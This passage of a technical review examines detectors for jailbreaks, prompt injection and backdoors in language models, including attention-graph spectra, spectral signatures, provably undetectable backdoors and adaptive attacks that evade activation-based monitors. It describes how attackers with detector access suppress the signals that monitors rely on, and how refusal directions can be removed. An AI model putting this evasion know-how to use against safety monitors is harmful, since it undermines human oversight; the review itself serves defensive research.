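Damage to the embeddings could explain some of this. A model that receives a distorted prompt may give a vague or incoherent answer, which would count as a failed attack. The scoring can't rule this out because it relies on Perspective API, which rates text for toxicity. Perspective API could also rate a politely worded weapon recipe as safe.

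Checking for such damage requires measuring how well the model handles ordinary tasks with the filter on. Darabi and colleagues say that the filter does not degrade harmless content, but for "clean" data they report only reductions in toxicity, of at most two points, and no task accuracy. The data may not be clean either, because for all four vision-language models listed, the reductions exactly match figures that the 2025 version describes as attack success rates for adversarial text paired with clean images. So the results don't establish how much the filter reduces ordinary performance.

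It does cost little time on most models. Processing took 14 milliseconds longer on LLaVA and 76 milliseconds longer on Llama.

The filter requires a set of clean embeddings and the ability to replace an embedding before the rest of the model processes it. A customer who can only send text to a company's model couldn't use it, although the paper describes it as working without model access. The filter also changes every input without flagging any, so an operator would not learn which users had sent harmful prompts.

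### Attention as a graph

*Spectral Guardrails*, an ICML 2026 paper on prompt injection, takes its spectrum from attention. Each attention head gives a token a set of weights, adding up to 1, over the tokens it reads. These weights can be treated as links in a graph whose nodes are the tokens. Noël (2026), in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, a separate paper about faulty tool calls, sets out a standard construction:

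1. For each pair of tokens, average the weights in the two directions to get a single link strength.
2. Average these strengths over all the heads in a layer, and put them in a matrix W.
3. Compute the Laplacian, L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix containing the total link strength of each token.

The smallest eigenvalue of L is always zero. The second-smallest, λ₂, is the algebraic connectivity. It equals the lowest possible value of

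the sum over all pairs of wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²

when each token i receives a number xᵢ, the numbers add up to zero and their squares add up to 1. If the graph falls into two disconnected parts, λ₂ is zero, because each part can have its own number without any link joining different numbers.

In a four-token example, A and B belong to the operator's instructions, and C and D belong to text from a user. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the first case, every token gives a weight of 0.3 to each earlier token and the remainder to itself. Averaging each weight between two tokens with the zero weight in the opposite direction gives six links of strength 0.15, so λ₂ is 0.6.

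Now suppose that C and D mostly ignore the operator. They give A and B weights of only 0.05 each, while B gives A a weight of 0.8 and D gives C the same. The Laplacian becomes:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | −0.4 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| B | −0.4 | 0.45 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| C | −0.025 | −0.025 | 0.45 | −0.4 |
| D | −0.025 | −0.025 | −0.4 | 0.45 |

If A and B are given the number ½ and C and D the number −½, the only differences are across the four links of strength 0.025. Each difference is 1, so λ₂ is 0.1. The total link strength is 0.9 in both cases, so the fall in λ₂ from 0.6 to 0.1 comes entirely from where the attention goes.

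The defender can compute λ₂ from a single prompt, whereas a spectral signature requires a batch. The contamination rate ε therefore has no effect on λ₂.

### Must a successful injection lower connectivity?

*Spectral Guardrails* presents a theorem that a successful injection must collapse the attention graph's algebraic connectivity, λ₂. This can't follow from the definition of attention alone. A model could have every token always attend equally to itself and all earlier tokens, with a feed-forward network that makes the model obey any text containing the word "ignore". Injections would succeed, yet λ₂ would be the same for every prompt of a given length. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, point out that attention weights don't depend on the values, the vectors that carry content from one token to another. Two prompts can therefore have the same graph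 while the model moves different information through it.

To reach the theorem's conclusion, one has to assume something about how trained models behave. The natural route has three premises:

- Ordinary prompts produce well-connected graphs.
- An injection succeeds only by drawing attention away from the operator's instructions.
- This shift leaves only weak links between two groups of tokens.

The assumption that ordinary prompts are well connected can fail because of grammar alone. In the second layer of Phi-3, a small language model, *Spectral Archaeology* (2026) reports an average connectivity of 0.90 for active sentences and 0.14 for passive ones. Connectivity also varies with text length. Dahlem and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between λ₂ and text length on GPT-2, and correcting for length reversed the correlation to −0.61.

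Connectivity also depends on how the researcher builds the graph. Many language models direct a large share of attention to the first token, whatever it is. If an extra first token received 40% of the attention of A, B, C and D, and the other weights shrank in proportion, connectivity would be 0.56 in the first case and 0.26 in the second, reducing the sixfold difference to roughly twofold. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) avoids this by excluding special opening tokens and rescaling the remaining weights.

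There is better evidence that **successful injections draw attention away from the original instruction**. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues identified attention heads whose focus shifts from that instruction to the injected one, and used them to detect attacks without computing a spectrum. *AlignSentinel* (2026) reports weaker attention to the higher-priority instruction when an instruction in the input conflicts with it, but not when one agrees with it.

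Still, attention may be only part of the cause. *IterInject* (2026) examines 28 successful injections on Qwen3.5-27B. These drew more attention than failed ones in a few heads in layers 31 to 47, but blocking attention to the injected text in those layers stopped only 32% of the attacks. The text may already have influenced other tokens in earlier layers, but the result doesn't support the claim that success requires a continuing shift of attention. Averaging over all heads could also hide a change in only a few of them.

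**The shift leaves weak links.** If it does, low connectivity follows. When a group of s tokens out of n has links of total strength c to the rest,

λ₂ ≤ c × (1/s + 1/(n − s))

In the four-token example, this gives 0.1 × (½ + ½) = 0.1, the value found above. But injected text can remain strongly connected to the rest of the input. An instruction to disregard an earlier rule may require the model to read that rule, which could strengthen the links between the two texts. If later tokens all attend to the injected text, it can become a hub that connects the rest of the graph.

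A study of false answers by Dahlem and colleagues gives further reason for doubt. They used a related measure of how easily attention connects different parts of a text. False answers tended to have unusually low connectivity on one benchmark and unusually high connectivity on another. Injections might behave more consistently, but experiments would have to show that.

The bound also shows that a single weakly connected token, perhaps a stray punctuation mark, can keep λ₂ low. With s = 1, if one token's links total 0.05 in a 200-token prompt, λ₂ is at most about 0.05, however well connected the other 199 tokens are. Low connectivity therefore would not imply an injection, even if every successful injection lowered it.

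### Results on seven models

The detector in *Spectral Guardrails* is a probe that combines several measures, including λ₂, across layers, so it could work even if the theorem fails. On seven models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters, it reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.99. It outperformed DeBERTa-v3, a text classifier, on two of three benchmarks.

The comparison with TF-IDF, which scores texts by the words they contain, is more informative. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses TF-IDF as a lower bound on how well a detector can recognise attacks from wording alone. On the benchmark where wording was least useful for detection, the graph probe had an AUROC of 0.965 and TF-IDF had 0.951. Wording was therefore enough to identify most attacks even there, and the probe added little.

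*Spectral Guardrails* argues that text-based detectors fail on paraphrased attacks because the telltale words are gone, while the fracture in the attention graph remains. The difference of 0.014 doesn't test this, because TF-IDF still had plenty of telltale words to use. A direct test would run both detectors on the same attacks before and after rewording, and reword the harmless prompts in the same way. Attention weights depend on the text, so the probe can still respond to wording, grammar or length even though it never reads the text directly.

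In Dahlem and colleagues' work on false answers, answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.96 on one benchmark, and controlling for length lowered the AUROC of spectral measures by up to 0.28. If injected prompts are longer than harmless ones, a graph probe's score could also partly reflect length, so length deserves a separate check.

One of Noël's graph measures had an AUROC of 0.541, close to chance, for detecting faulty tool calls on Llama-3.1-8B. He describes it as a near-perfect detector because it caught 213 of the 217 faulty calls. That detection rate is misleading because only 23.6% of the measure's flags were correct, so it must have flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls.

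### Injection, harm or disturbance

To use attention graphs, a defender needs the model's attention weights, which many fast implementations never store in full. For 10,000 tokens, each head's attention matrix has 100 million entries. Noël estimates that his method adds 10 to 50 milliseconds for sequences under 200 tokens, but an injection may be hidden in a much longer document. The method also needs labelled examples, although Noël calls it training-free. He uses held-out examples to choose the measure, layer, threshold and direction of the test, and suggests using 50 to 100 of them.

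Even with good labels, such a detector tests for conflict between instructions rather than harm. A plain request for malware may contain no conflict, and the model can attend to all of it normally. An injected instruction to answer in French conflicts with the operator's wishes but does little harm.

A changed graph may not mean that an attack worked. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a request for a cake recipe to which an attacker added an instruction to explain how to make a bomb. The attack failed, and the model predicted the same next token as before, but the graph of internal components contributing to that prediction became much simpler. That graph is not built on attention weights, but if attention graphs respond in the same way, a detector would flag attempted injections whether or not they succeeded, which could still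 be useful to an operator.

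## What happens when the attacker knows the detector

Almost all the results so far come from inputs written without the detector in mind. An attacker who knows how the detector works can look for inputs whose activations look ordinary to it. The case for spectral detection therefore depends on its fourth premise, that an attacker cannot remove the gap between harmful and harmless activations without ruining the attack.

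### A guarantee with a condition

Lemma 3.1 guarantees that a spectral score will separate the two groups if the squared gap ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε. It offers no guarantee for smaller gaps, and the covariance matrix of the mixture shows what happens as the gap shrinks:

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

Suppose an attacker finds harmful inputs whose activations have the same mean and covariance as harmless ones. Then Δ is zero and Σ_W equals Σ_D, so the mixture's covariance reduces to Σ_D, the covariance of clean data. Its top eigenvector therefore holds no information about the attack. Whitening and quantum entropy scores also rely on means and covariances, so they can't detect the attack either, and collecting more data doesn't help. A probe might still separate the groups if their activations differ in some other way.

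An attacker can succeed with much less. In the earlier example of planes labelled as birds, halving the gap would have cut its contribution to the variance from 384 to 96, well below the variance of 285 in the widest direction of the clean data. The top eigenvector would then probably have aligned with some ordinary difference between birds.

The guarantee for VLMGuard has the same limit. With the values Fang and colleagues measured for the top three directions at ε = 0.5%, their lower bound on the difference between the groups' average scores is positive only if the gap exceeds about 3σ.

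In robust statistics, missing an attack that adds little variance does little harm, because the adversary wants to move the mean and such an attack can't move it far. But an attacker who poisons a classifier to respond to a trigger, or sends a jailbreak to get a harmful answer, doesn't need to move the average activation. If successful attacks do produce large gaps between the mean activations of harmful and clean inputs, this must be because of how networks learn, since it doesn't follow from the covariance formula.

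### The barrier proposed in 2018

Tran and colleagues suggested that training amplifies the trigger. They argued that an undetectable attack would require either ruling out spectral signatures or showing that backpropagation, the standard training procedure, never creates them. But an attacker needs only one set of poisoned examples whose activations training doesn't displace very far. In their threat model, the attacker sees the training data and knows the network's architecture and training algorithm, and so can check a set by training a copy of the network and inspecting its activations.

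Attacks soon got past this barrier. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports an attack whose poisoned images the method missed entirely for most of the class pairs tested. The code-model watermark described earlier also left almost no spectral trace. Simple attacks therefore commonly produce spectral signatures, but training does not always do so.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

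Cryptography offers stronger evidence, because it can show that whole classes of detectors must fail. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a client, such as a bank judging loan applications, that pays an outside company to train a classifier. A dishonest company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any input by changing the input slightly.

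They call a backdoor undetectable if no algorithm that runs in polynomial time can tell the backdoored classifier from an honest one. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while a white-box tester sees all the weights and the training data. The paper has three main results of this kind:

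| Result | Models covered | Tester's access | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2.1 | Any training procedure | Black-box | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert (one-way functions) |
| Theorem 2.2 | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | White-box | Certain lattice problems, used in modern cryptography, are hard |
| Claim A.4 | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | White-box | Finding a small, fully connected group hidden in a random graph is hard (planted clique) |

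All three assumptions are standard but unproven. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that spectral signatures and SPECTRE must fail against the white-box backdoors unless these methods can solve the underlying hard problems.

The third result is closely related to spectral detection. The hidden units' weights should vary equally in every direction, but in the backdoored network they vary slightly more along one secret direction. The obvious test looks for that direction in the top eigenvector. By the BBP threshold, with m hidden units and d inputs, the extra variance must exceed √(d/m), which is 1 when m equals d, to show up in the top eigenvalue. Below that threshold, spectral detection fails, and so does every other efficient test if the planted clique assumption holds.

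These theorems don't rule out detecting poisoned data. In the white-box constructions, the company tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so there are no poisoned examples to find. Goldwasser and colleagues cite spectral defences as a reason to think that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably fail their definition of undetectability.

The tester also has to judge the model without seeing an input that triggers the backdoor. A defender who monitors inputs may do better. In the ReLU network, for example, triggered inputs produce larger activations than ordinary ones, which the defender might notice. The white-box results cover only shallow networks whose first layer stays random, and the paper leaves open whether these backdoors could survive further training.

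### Triggers that look like ordinary features

Even with unlimited computing power, a defender has to decide what counts as a backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the clean data or the attack. Researchers in robust statistics often assume that clean data is roughly Gaussian, but no comparable description exists for photographs.

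They support this with examples rather than a theorem. If enough cats in a training set wear hats, a classifier learns to associate hats with cats, and adding a hat to another picture pushes its answer towards "cat". The training pictures look plausible and their labels are correct. Some triggers work without any tampering with the training data. ImageNet, a large image collection, contains enough natural pictures of tennis balls that an attacker can change a classifier's answer by adding a ball to a picture. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also reports that most kinds of injected backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

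A spectral score might find the cats with hats, but it couldn't establish whether someone had put them there to deceive the model, and a reviewer who looked at them would see nothing wrong. The argument is weaker for harmful prompts, because the harm lies in what a prompt asks for, and a reviewer can usually judge that by reading the flagged prompt.

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that depends on the attack's success. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on examples that have it. They then assume that the trigger is stronger than any other equally common feature. An effective trigger must be strong at some number of poisoned examples, because it has no effect on the output when there are none and controls the output when there are many. If another feature were stronger,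 it would make a better trigger.

They prove that the poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem, given this assumption and a second one about how well a linear formula predicts the results of training. Solving the problem exactly is too slow, so they approximate the solution. They tested the method on eight standard attacks on CIFAR-10, none of them designed to evade a particular detector. After filtering and retraining, the networks classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly for every attack. With spectral signatures, the figure was above 78% for four attacks, 72% for another and at most 31% for the other three. With SPECTRE, which was tested on six of the attacks, it ranged from 20% to 81%.

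The new assumption can fail too. In one test, networks trained on half of the data had already learned the trigger so well that another poisoned example made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was close to zero, and the method identified the poison with an AUROC of only 0.609. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the AUROC to 0.993. The method also requires a lot of computation, with 100,000 trained networks per experiment, and it has no direct equivalent for prompts, since a chatbot's operator doesn't retrain the model on each one.

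### When a defender can catch a trigger

The theory also has positive results. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who sees one input at a time and must decide whether it sets off a backdoor. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function f and the distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
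3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share η of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must tell which.

The defender can inspect the function completely. Theorem 4.1 gives the best possible success rate when computing time is unlimited. It is roughly

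1 − constant × VC × η

and never less than one half. Here VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the allowed functions can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Reliable detection is possible only when η is much smaller than 1/VC. If the VC dimension is a billion, the backdoor must affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

The defence behind this theorem learns many new functions, each from a small random sample of the suspect function's answers. A rare backdoor seldom affects these samples, so most of the new functions give the original answer on the trigger. If the majority disagree with the suspect function on an input, the defender raises an alarm. The defence doesn't involve outlying activations, and its general version takes exponential time.

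With limited computing time, the outcome depends on which functions the attacker may use. Any efficiently learnable class of functions also has an efficient defence. But Theorem 5.5 shows that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits, which can represent almost any practical computation. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that programs can be scrambled so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour.

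One of the positive results resembles activation monitoring. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long series to single them out. If inputs are uniformly random and the tree has polynomial size, Theorem 6.1 shows that the defender can detect the trigger by flagging any input that goes through too many tests. This check takes no longer than running the tree once.

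The same approach can fail on other kinds of function. Christiano and colleagues give an example of a logical formula that differs from the clean one on a single input. On random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so no gate receives an unusual combination when the trigger arrives. The same function can also be written with a component that switches on for only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs, where n is the number of input bits. A trigger's internal trace therefore depends on how the model computes its answer as well as on what the answer is. A spectral detector relies on training to produce a model in which that trace is visible.

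The positive theorems also require a random trigger. If the attacker could choose it, the clean and backdoored functions could swap roles and the defender couldn't tell them apart. Someone writing a jailbreak chooses the prompt, so these guarantees don't cover jailbreaks. The impossibility results don't settle whether jailbreaks can be detected either, because a harmful request need not depend on a backdoor hidden in the model.

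### VLMGuard under attack

The most direct evidence on harmful prompts comes from defenders who attacked their own detectors. Fang and colleagues tested VLMGuard against an attacker with full access to the detector, including its weights, singular vectors and threshold. The attacker could alter the image slightly but not the text, the model or its training data. On VLGuard and MSSBench, VLMGuard's AUROC with Qwen fell from 0.920 to 0.824. Two other activation-based detectors, HiddenDetect and ASTRA, dropped to 0.489 and 0.558 under the same kind of attack.

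VLMGuard retained some ability to detect harmful prompts, but AUROC alone doesn't show how useful it would be. Fang and colleagues don't report the TPR at 1% FPR under attack or how often the altered prompts still got harmful answers.

Two other tests are harder to interpret. In one, the attacker could see the detector's scores and pick the reworded prompts that scored lowest. These still averaged 0.887 out of 1, but without the scores for harmless prompts, we can't tell how many would have escaped detection. In the other, the harmful request was in the picture instead of the text, and the AUROC rose to 0.957. The attacked prompts all shared one format, which may have made them easier to detect.

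None of the three tests tampers with the detector's training data. But VLMGuard learns from users' prompts, so anyone with an account could try to influence it. The second stage may train on as few as 20 supposedly harmful examples, and a few planted prompts could make up a large share of them.

### A detector that held up better

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, compared five detectors under attack. Their own detector, MTK, isn't spectral. It keeps 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts, and at each layer it sorts all 1,600 by distance from a new prompt's activation, nearest first. It records the average position in this order of the ten nearest harmless references, which is low if the new prompt lies among harmless ones. An anomaly detector trained on harmless prompts flags unusual sequences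 of these averages across the layers.

The attacker knew the model's weights and the detector. The table gives results for Llama 2, with thresholds set to allow about 5% false positives. The last column is an estimate of how often an attack both obtained a harmful answer and escaped detection.

| Detector | Ordinary attacks caught | Adaptive attacks caught | Adaptive attacks that worked undetected |
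|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 78% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 50% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 48% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 17% |

On Vicuna, another language model, the other four caught no adaptive attacks, while MTK caught 85%, the figure in the paper's abstract.

HiddenDetect compares activations with a fixed refusal direction, SaP checks whether an activation lies inside a learned safe region, and HSF applies a small classifier to the last layer. A spectral score is also a fixed function of the activation once the defender has chosen the eigenvectors. With three eigenvectors and 4,096 dimensions, an attacker only has to keep three numbers near their usual values and can vary the activation freely in the other 4,093 directions. Ignoring most directions makes the score less sensitive to noise but easier to evade. A plain spectral score might therefore be vulnerable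 too, although neither study tested one under attack.

An attacker can't optimise against MTK's rankings with the usual gradient methods, so Zhang and colleagues used substitutes, and a better attack might do more damage. Their attacks started from AdvBench requests, and some of the harmful reference prompts also came from AdvBench. This overlap could have favoured MTK, although in tests without adaptive attacks, replacing these references with prompts from another collection made little difference on average.

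MTK's detection rate also varied widely, from 29% to 100% across the 27 versions of the adaptive attack that Zhang and colleagues tried on Llama 2. They estimate that no version worked undetected more than 19% of the time. They get this figure by multiplying the attack's success rate by the share of attacks that escaped detection, which is valid only if success and escaping detection are unrelated. In one version, 38% of attacks obtained a harmful answer and 48% escaped detection. The product is 18%, but the share that did both could be anywhere from zero to 38%.

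### What limits the attacker

Hiding from a detector can make an attack less effective. MTK caught one version of an attack 29% of the time, but that version obtained a harmful answer in only 21% of attempts. A milder version succeeded 62% of the time, but MTK caught it 80% of the time. Evading the other detectors reduced success less. Attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 57% to 81% of the time while those detectors caught at most 28% of them.

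How much an attacker must give up to evade the detector therefore depends on whether the detector measures something the attack needs. It does in robust mean estimation, and Khaddaj and colleagues try to do the same for backdoors by measuring how strongly a trigger affects the model. A comparable guarantee for harmful prompts would require proof that the model can't give a harmful answer without producing activations that the detector flags, which none of the theorems above provides.

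Secrecy may also limit attackers. Most users of a commercial chatbot see only its replies, so tests with full access to the detector probably overstate what these users can do. But secrecy may be incomplete. Fang and colleagues suggest that a closed model could use VLMGuard with activations from a separate, openly available model. An attacker could download that model and study its activations, even without the detector's own weights. If blocks are visible, the attacker also learns when an attempt has failed.

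An attacker's chance of success also grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt against MTK had an independent 17% chance of working undetected, ten attempts would give about an 84% chance of at least one success. If the operator suspended an account after its first flag, the attacker would succeed before being suspended less than a fifth of the time. But a 5% false-positive rate makes that rule impractical, because an ordinary user who sent 20 prompts would have a 64% chance of being flagged at least once.

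Fang and colleagues recommend human review of flagged prompts and treat VLMGuard as one of several layers of defence. Extra layers help most when their errors are unrelated. If two detectors each miss 24% of attacks independently, only about 6% get past both. An attacker who knows both detectors can look for prompts that evade both, which could let up to 24% through. Adding a detector can also increase false alarms. Two detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless prompts could together flag up to 10%.

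A defensive layer can be useful without detecting anything. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a defender can neutralise small malicious changes to an input by adding random noise and averaging the model's outputs over several noisy copies. This works even when the backdoor is undetectable, but the noise must be much larger than the attacker's change, and more noise makes the model less accurate. It also offers little protection against a harmful request in plain language, which contains no small change for the noise to neutralise.

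## What the results say about how models represent harm

Harmful prompts are much easier to find with labels than by variance, largely because the mean gap Δ is nearly perpendicular to the top eigenvector of harmless prompts. Llorente-Saguer measured an average angle of 82° between the two across 12 small models. A random direction lies about 88° from the gap, so the gap lines up with ordinary variation only slightly more than expected by chance.

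### Why labels help so much

Someone with labels can subtract the average activation for harmless inputs from the average for harmful ones. Differences in topic, length and language within each group mostly cancel out in the averages, so it doesn't matter that other directions have more variance. A defender without labels can use only the variances, and the difference between the two averages may add very little to them.

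We can estimate how little variance the gap adds from the labelled detector's scores. Projecting prompts onto the gap gave a mean AUROC of 0.975. If both groups are normally distributed with equal variance along the gap, it must be about 2.8 standard deviations long. The same assumption predicts a TPR of 0.67 at 1% FPR, close to the measured 0.706. By the covariance formula, a gap of that length raises the variance along its own direction by 4% when ε is 0.5%, and by 37% when ε is 5%. Even if half of the prompts were harmful, the variance would only triple. Any harmless direction with more than three times the original variance would therefore have more variance than the gap direction at every contamination rate, so a gap long enough for a very good probe can still be far too short to become the top eigenvector.

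The near-right angle may not hold for all models. Fang and colleagues found more than half of the gap's squared length within the top three directions of their mixtures. They used larger models and read activations at the last token, while Llorente-Saguer used max-pooling. Llorente-Saguer also compared the gap with only one eigenvector, so some of it may lie along the second or third eigenvector.

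### Reading a signal and using it

If a probe can detect harmful prompts, information about harm can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not use it. A classifier that counts words can also identify many harmful prompts, and any network that encodes the words in a prompt will contain the same information.

Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, trained a probe on every layer and reached accuracies of up to 99%, even on prompts that the model answered. They warn against treating this as evidence that the model uses the signal when it writes its reply. Llorente-Saguer gives the same warning about his directions.

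A causal experiment changes something inside the model and checks whether its behaviour changes. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, the model stopped refusing. Such an experiment establishes that a direction affects behaviour, but showing that the direction represents the concept it is named after takes further evidence.

### Is harm a single direction?

Llorente-Saguer tested whether the harm signal is concentrated along one direction or spread over many. He removed the gap direction from every activation and fitted a new direction to what remained. On four instruction-tuned models, the mean AUROC fell from about 0.99 to 0.60, and he concludes that the signal is concentrated along one direction.

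But the AUROC would probably have fallen even if harm had more than one direction. Removing the direction between two groups' averages gives the groups the same average along every remaining direction, at least in the data used for fitting. Suppose harmless prompts are centred on (0, 0), requests about malware on (10, 0) and an equal number of requests about fraud on (0, 10). The gap between the harmful and harmless averages is (5, 5), and removing its direction moves malware to (5, −5) and fraud to (−5, 5). Any direction that now ranks malware above the harmless prompts ranks fraud below them by the same amount, so the AUROC is about 0.5. The test would suggest that harm has one direction, although it has two in this example. A classifier that combines several directions would give a better test.

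The result also depends on how the researcher reads the activations. At the last token of prompts in the model's chat format, the refitted direction kept a mean AUROC of 0.78. That figure is uncertain because the paper gives both 0.813 and 0.601 for what appears to be the same test on Llama.

On those four models, max-pooling and reading the last token gave directions about 73° apart from the same prompts. Each direction worked well on the other kind of activation, with mean AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.940. Removing the last-token direction changed the AUROC of a refitted max-pooling detector by at most 0.02. The models seem to have two harm directions, but part of the angle may come from the pooling. For example, if one token has the activation (3, 0) and another has (0, 3), max-pooling gives (3, 3), which was not the activation at either token.

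Instruction tuning can also rotate the direction. In three model families, the direction rotated by 17° to 39° between the base model and the instruction-tuned one. In Gemma-3 it rotated by 73°. On the tuned Gemma-3 model, at a 1% false-positive rate, the base model's direction caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts, while the tuned model's own direction caught 75.1%. Chance differences between samples are unlikely to explain such a large rotation, because Mohammad, in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, reports that harm directions fitted to different random splits of the data have a cosine similarity above 0.97, or within about 14° of each other.

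The evidence is mixed on whether models represent different kinds of harm along a single direction. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) describes 55 probe directions, one for each kind of harm, that lie in a small subspace with one dominant direction. Steering the model along this dominant direction, or removing it, reduced harmful output with little loss of usefulness, so this part of the evidence is causal. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory study of 39 training checkpoints of the Olmo 3 7B model, reports that the directions for different kinds of harm share a structured space but do not converge on one line.

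Both findings can be true. Suppose each of 55 directions is the sum of two equally long components, one shared by all 55 and one unique to that direction, and all these components are at right angles to one another. Any two directions are then 60° apart, yet the shared component accounts for 51% of their total squared length and no other single direction accounts for more than 1%. Such an arrangement would weaken a spectral signal without destroying it. In the earlier example of ten kinds of harmful prompt, each displaced by 11σ, the gap added 5.7σ² to the variance when all ten shared a direction. It would add about 2.9σ² if their directions were only half shared in this way.

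Jailbreaks may not share a single direction. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* reports that the directions for its direct and scaffolded groups are nearly perpendicular, and presents this as evidence against a single refusal direction. Harmless prompts divide in the same way, so scaffolding could shift a jailbreak's activations along one direction while harmful content shifts them along another.

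### Recognising harm and refusing it

Recognising harm and refusing a request could be separate steps in a model, even if the first leads to the second. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for these steps at two different tokens, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole input, which comes after the markers that the chat format adds. They chose these tokens because removing the markers made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggested that refusal forms at the markers.

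They then examined the model's mistakes. At the last token of the instruction, the activations for harmful requests that the model had accepted still lay closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole input, they lay closer to those for harmless requests that the model had accepted. Harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. So activations at the earlier token mostly reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the later token mostly reflect whether the model will refuse.

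Steering experiments add causal evidence to these decoding results. Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction to a harmless prompt's activations could make the model refuse the prompt. To distinguish the two directions, Zhao, Huang and colleagues appended a question asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the prompt could cause harm. Adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

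The directions clearly have different effects, but it is less clear that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. The model could answer "No" because its judgement is unchanged, or because it is being pushed to refuse and "No" is a natural way to begin a refusal. Reversing the question, so that "Certainly" meant the prompt was safe, would help distinguish the two explanations.

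The harm and refusal signals look more separate in some layers than in others. *HARC* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B their directions are closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. Its fine-tuning method trains both signals to rise together on harmful prompts, and it reduced the average success rate of attacks on this model by a factor of about 4.7. But the same process also trained the model to write explicit refusals, so the improvement is weak evidence that linking the two signals caused it.

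In abliterated models, which have had their refusal direction deleted, Llorente-Saguer's labelled detectors separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC within 0.003 of that in the instruction-tuned originals. Deleting the refusal direction therefore leaves information about harm in place, though this doesn't show that the altered model still uses it. The result is less surprising given that, in his tests on instruction-tuned models, projecting out the last-token refusal direction left at least 99% of the length of the gap that his main detector used.

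LatentBiopsy's scores also barely changed after abliteration, but abliteration would not have affected the scores if the detector was responding to full stops. Zhao, Huang and colleagues provide better support. They fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, and the models complied, but the internal separation between harmful and harmless requests hardly changed.

Safety training apparently adds little to the separation between harmful and harmless prompts at the prompt's own tokens, whereas training a poisoned network amplifies the trigger and makes it stand out. Within each model family, the AUROC of Llorente-Saguer's best method varied by at most 0.013 across the base version, which has had no safety training, and the instruction-tuned and abliterated versions. Safety training might still amplify the gap at the later tokens where refusal forms. His detectors did work better on the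 last token of the chat format, but he couldn't include base models in that comparison because they have no chat format.

Refusal seems to follow a more consistent direction than harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that harm directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that a refusal direction taken from one language also works in others. A spectral method might therefore find refusal more easily than harm, because a shared direction concentrates the variance. But it would then mostly flag prompts the model would refuse anyway.

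### Do harmful prompts form a tight cluster?

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* describes harmful prompts as an extremely compact group because their angles vary little, with a standard deviation of 0.03 radians on the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 model against 0.27 for harmless prompts. If harmful prompts do sit close together, calling them "outliers" is misleading. Once enough had arrived, each would have close neighbours, so a detector that looks for isolated points would treat them as normal. A spectral method would do better, because points displaced in the same direction add to the same eigenvalue.

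A narrow range of angles to one direction doesn't mean that the prompts' activations are close together. The harmful activations lay about 103° from the eigenvector, and two vectors at that angle can be up to 154° apart. Random vectors would show a similarly narrow range. In 1,024 dimensions, their angles to any fixed direction have a standard deviation of about 1/√1024, or 0.031 radians. For Qwen2.5, which has 896 dimensions, the figure would be 0.033, and the measured values for the base and instruction-tuned models were 0.034 and 0.035. The average angle is unusual, however, because random vectors would average 90°.

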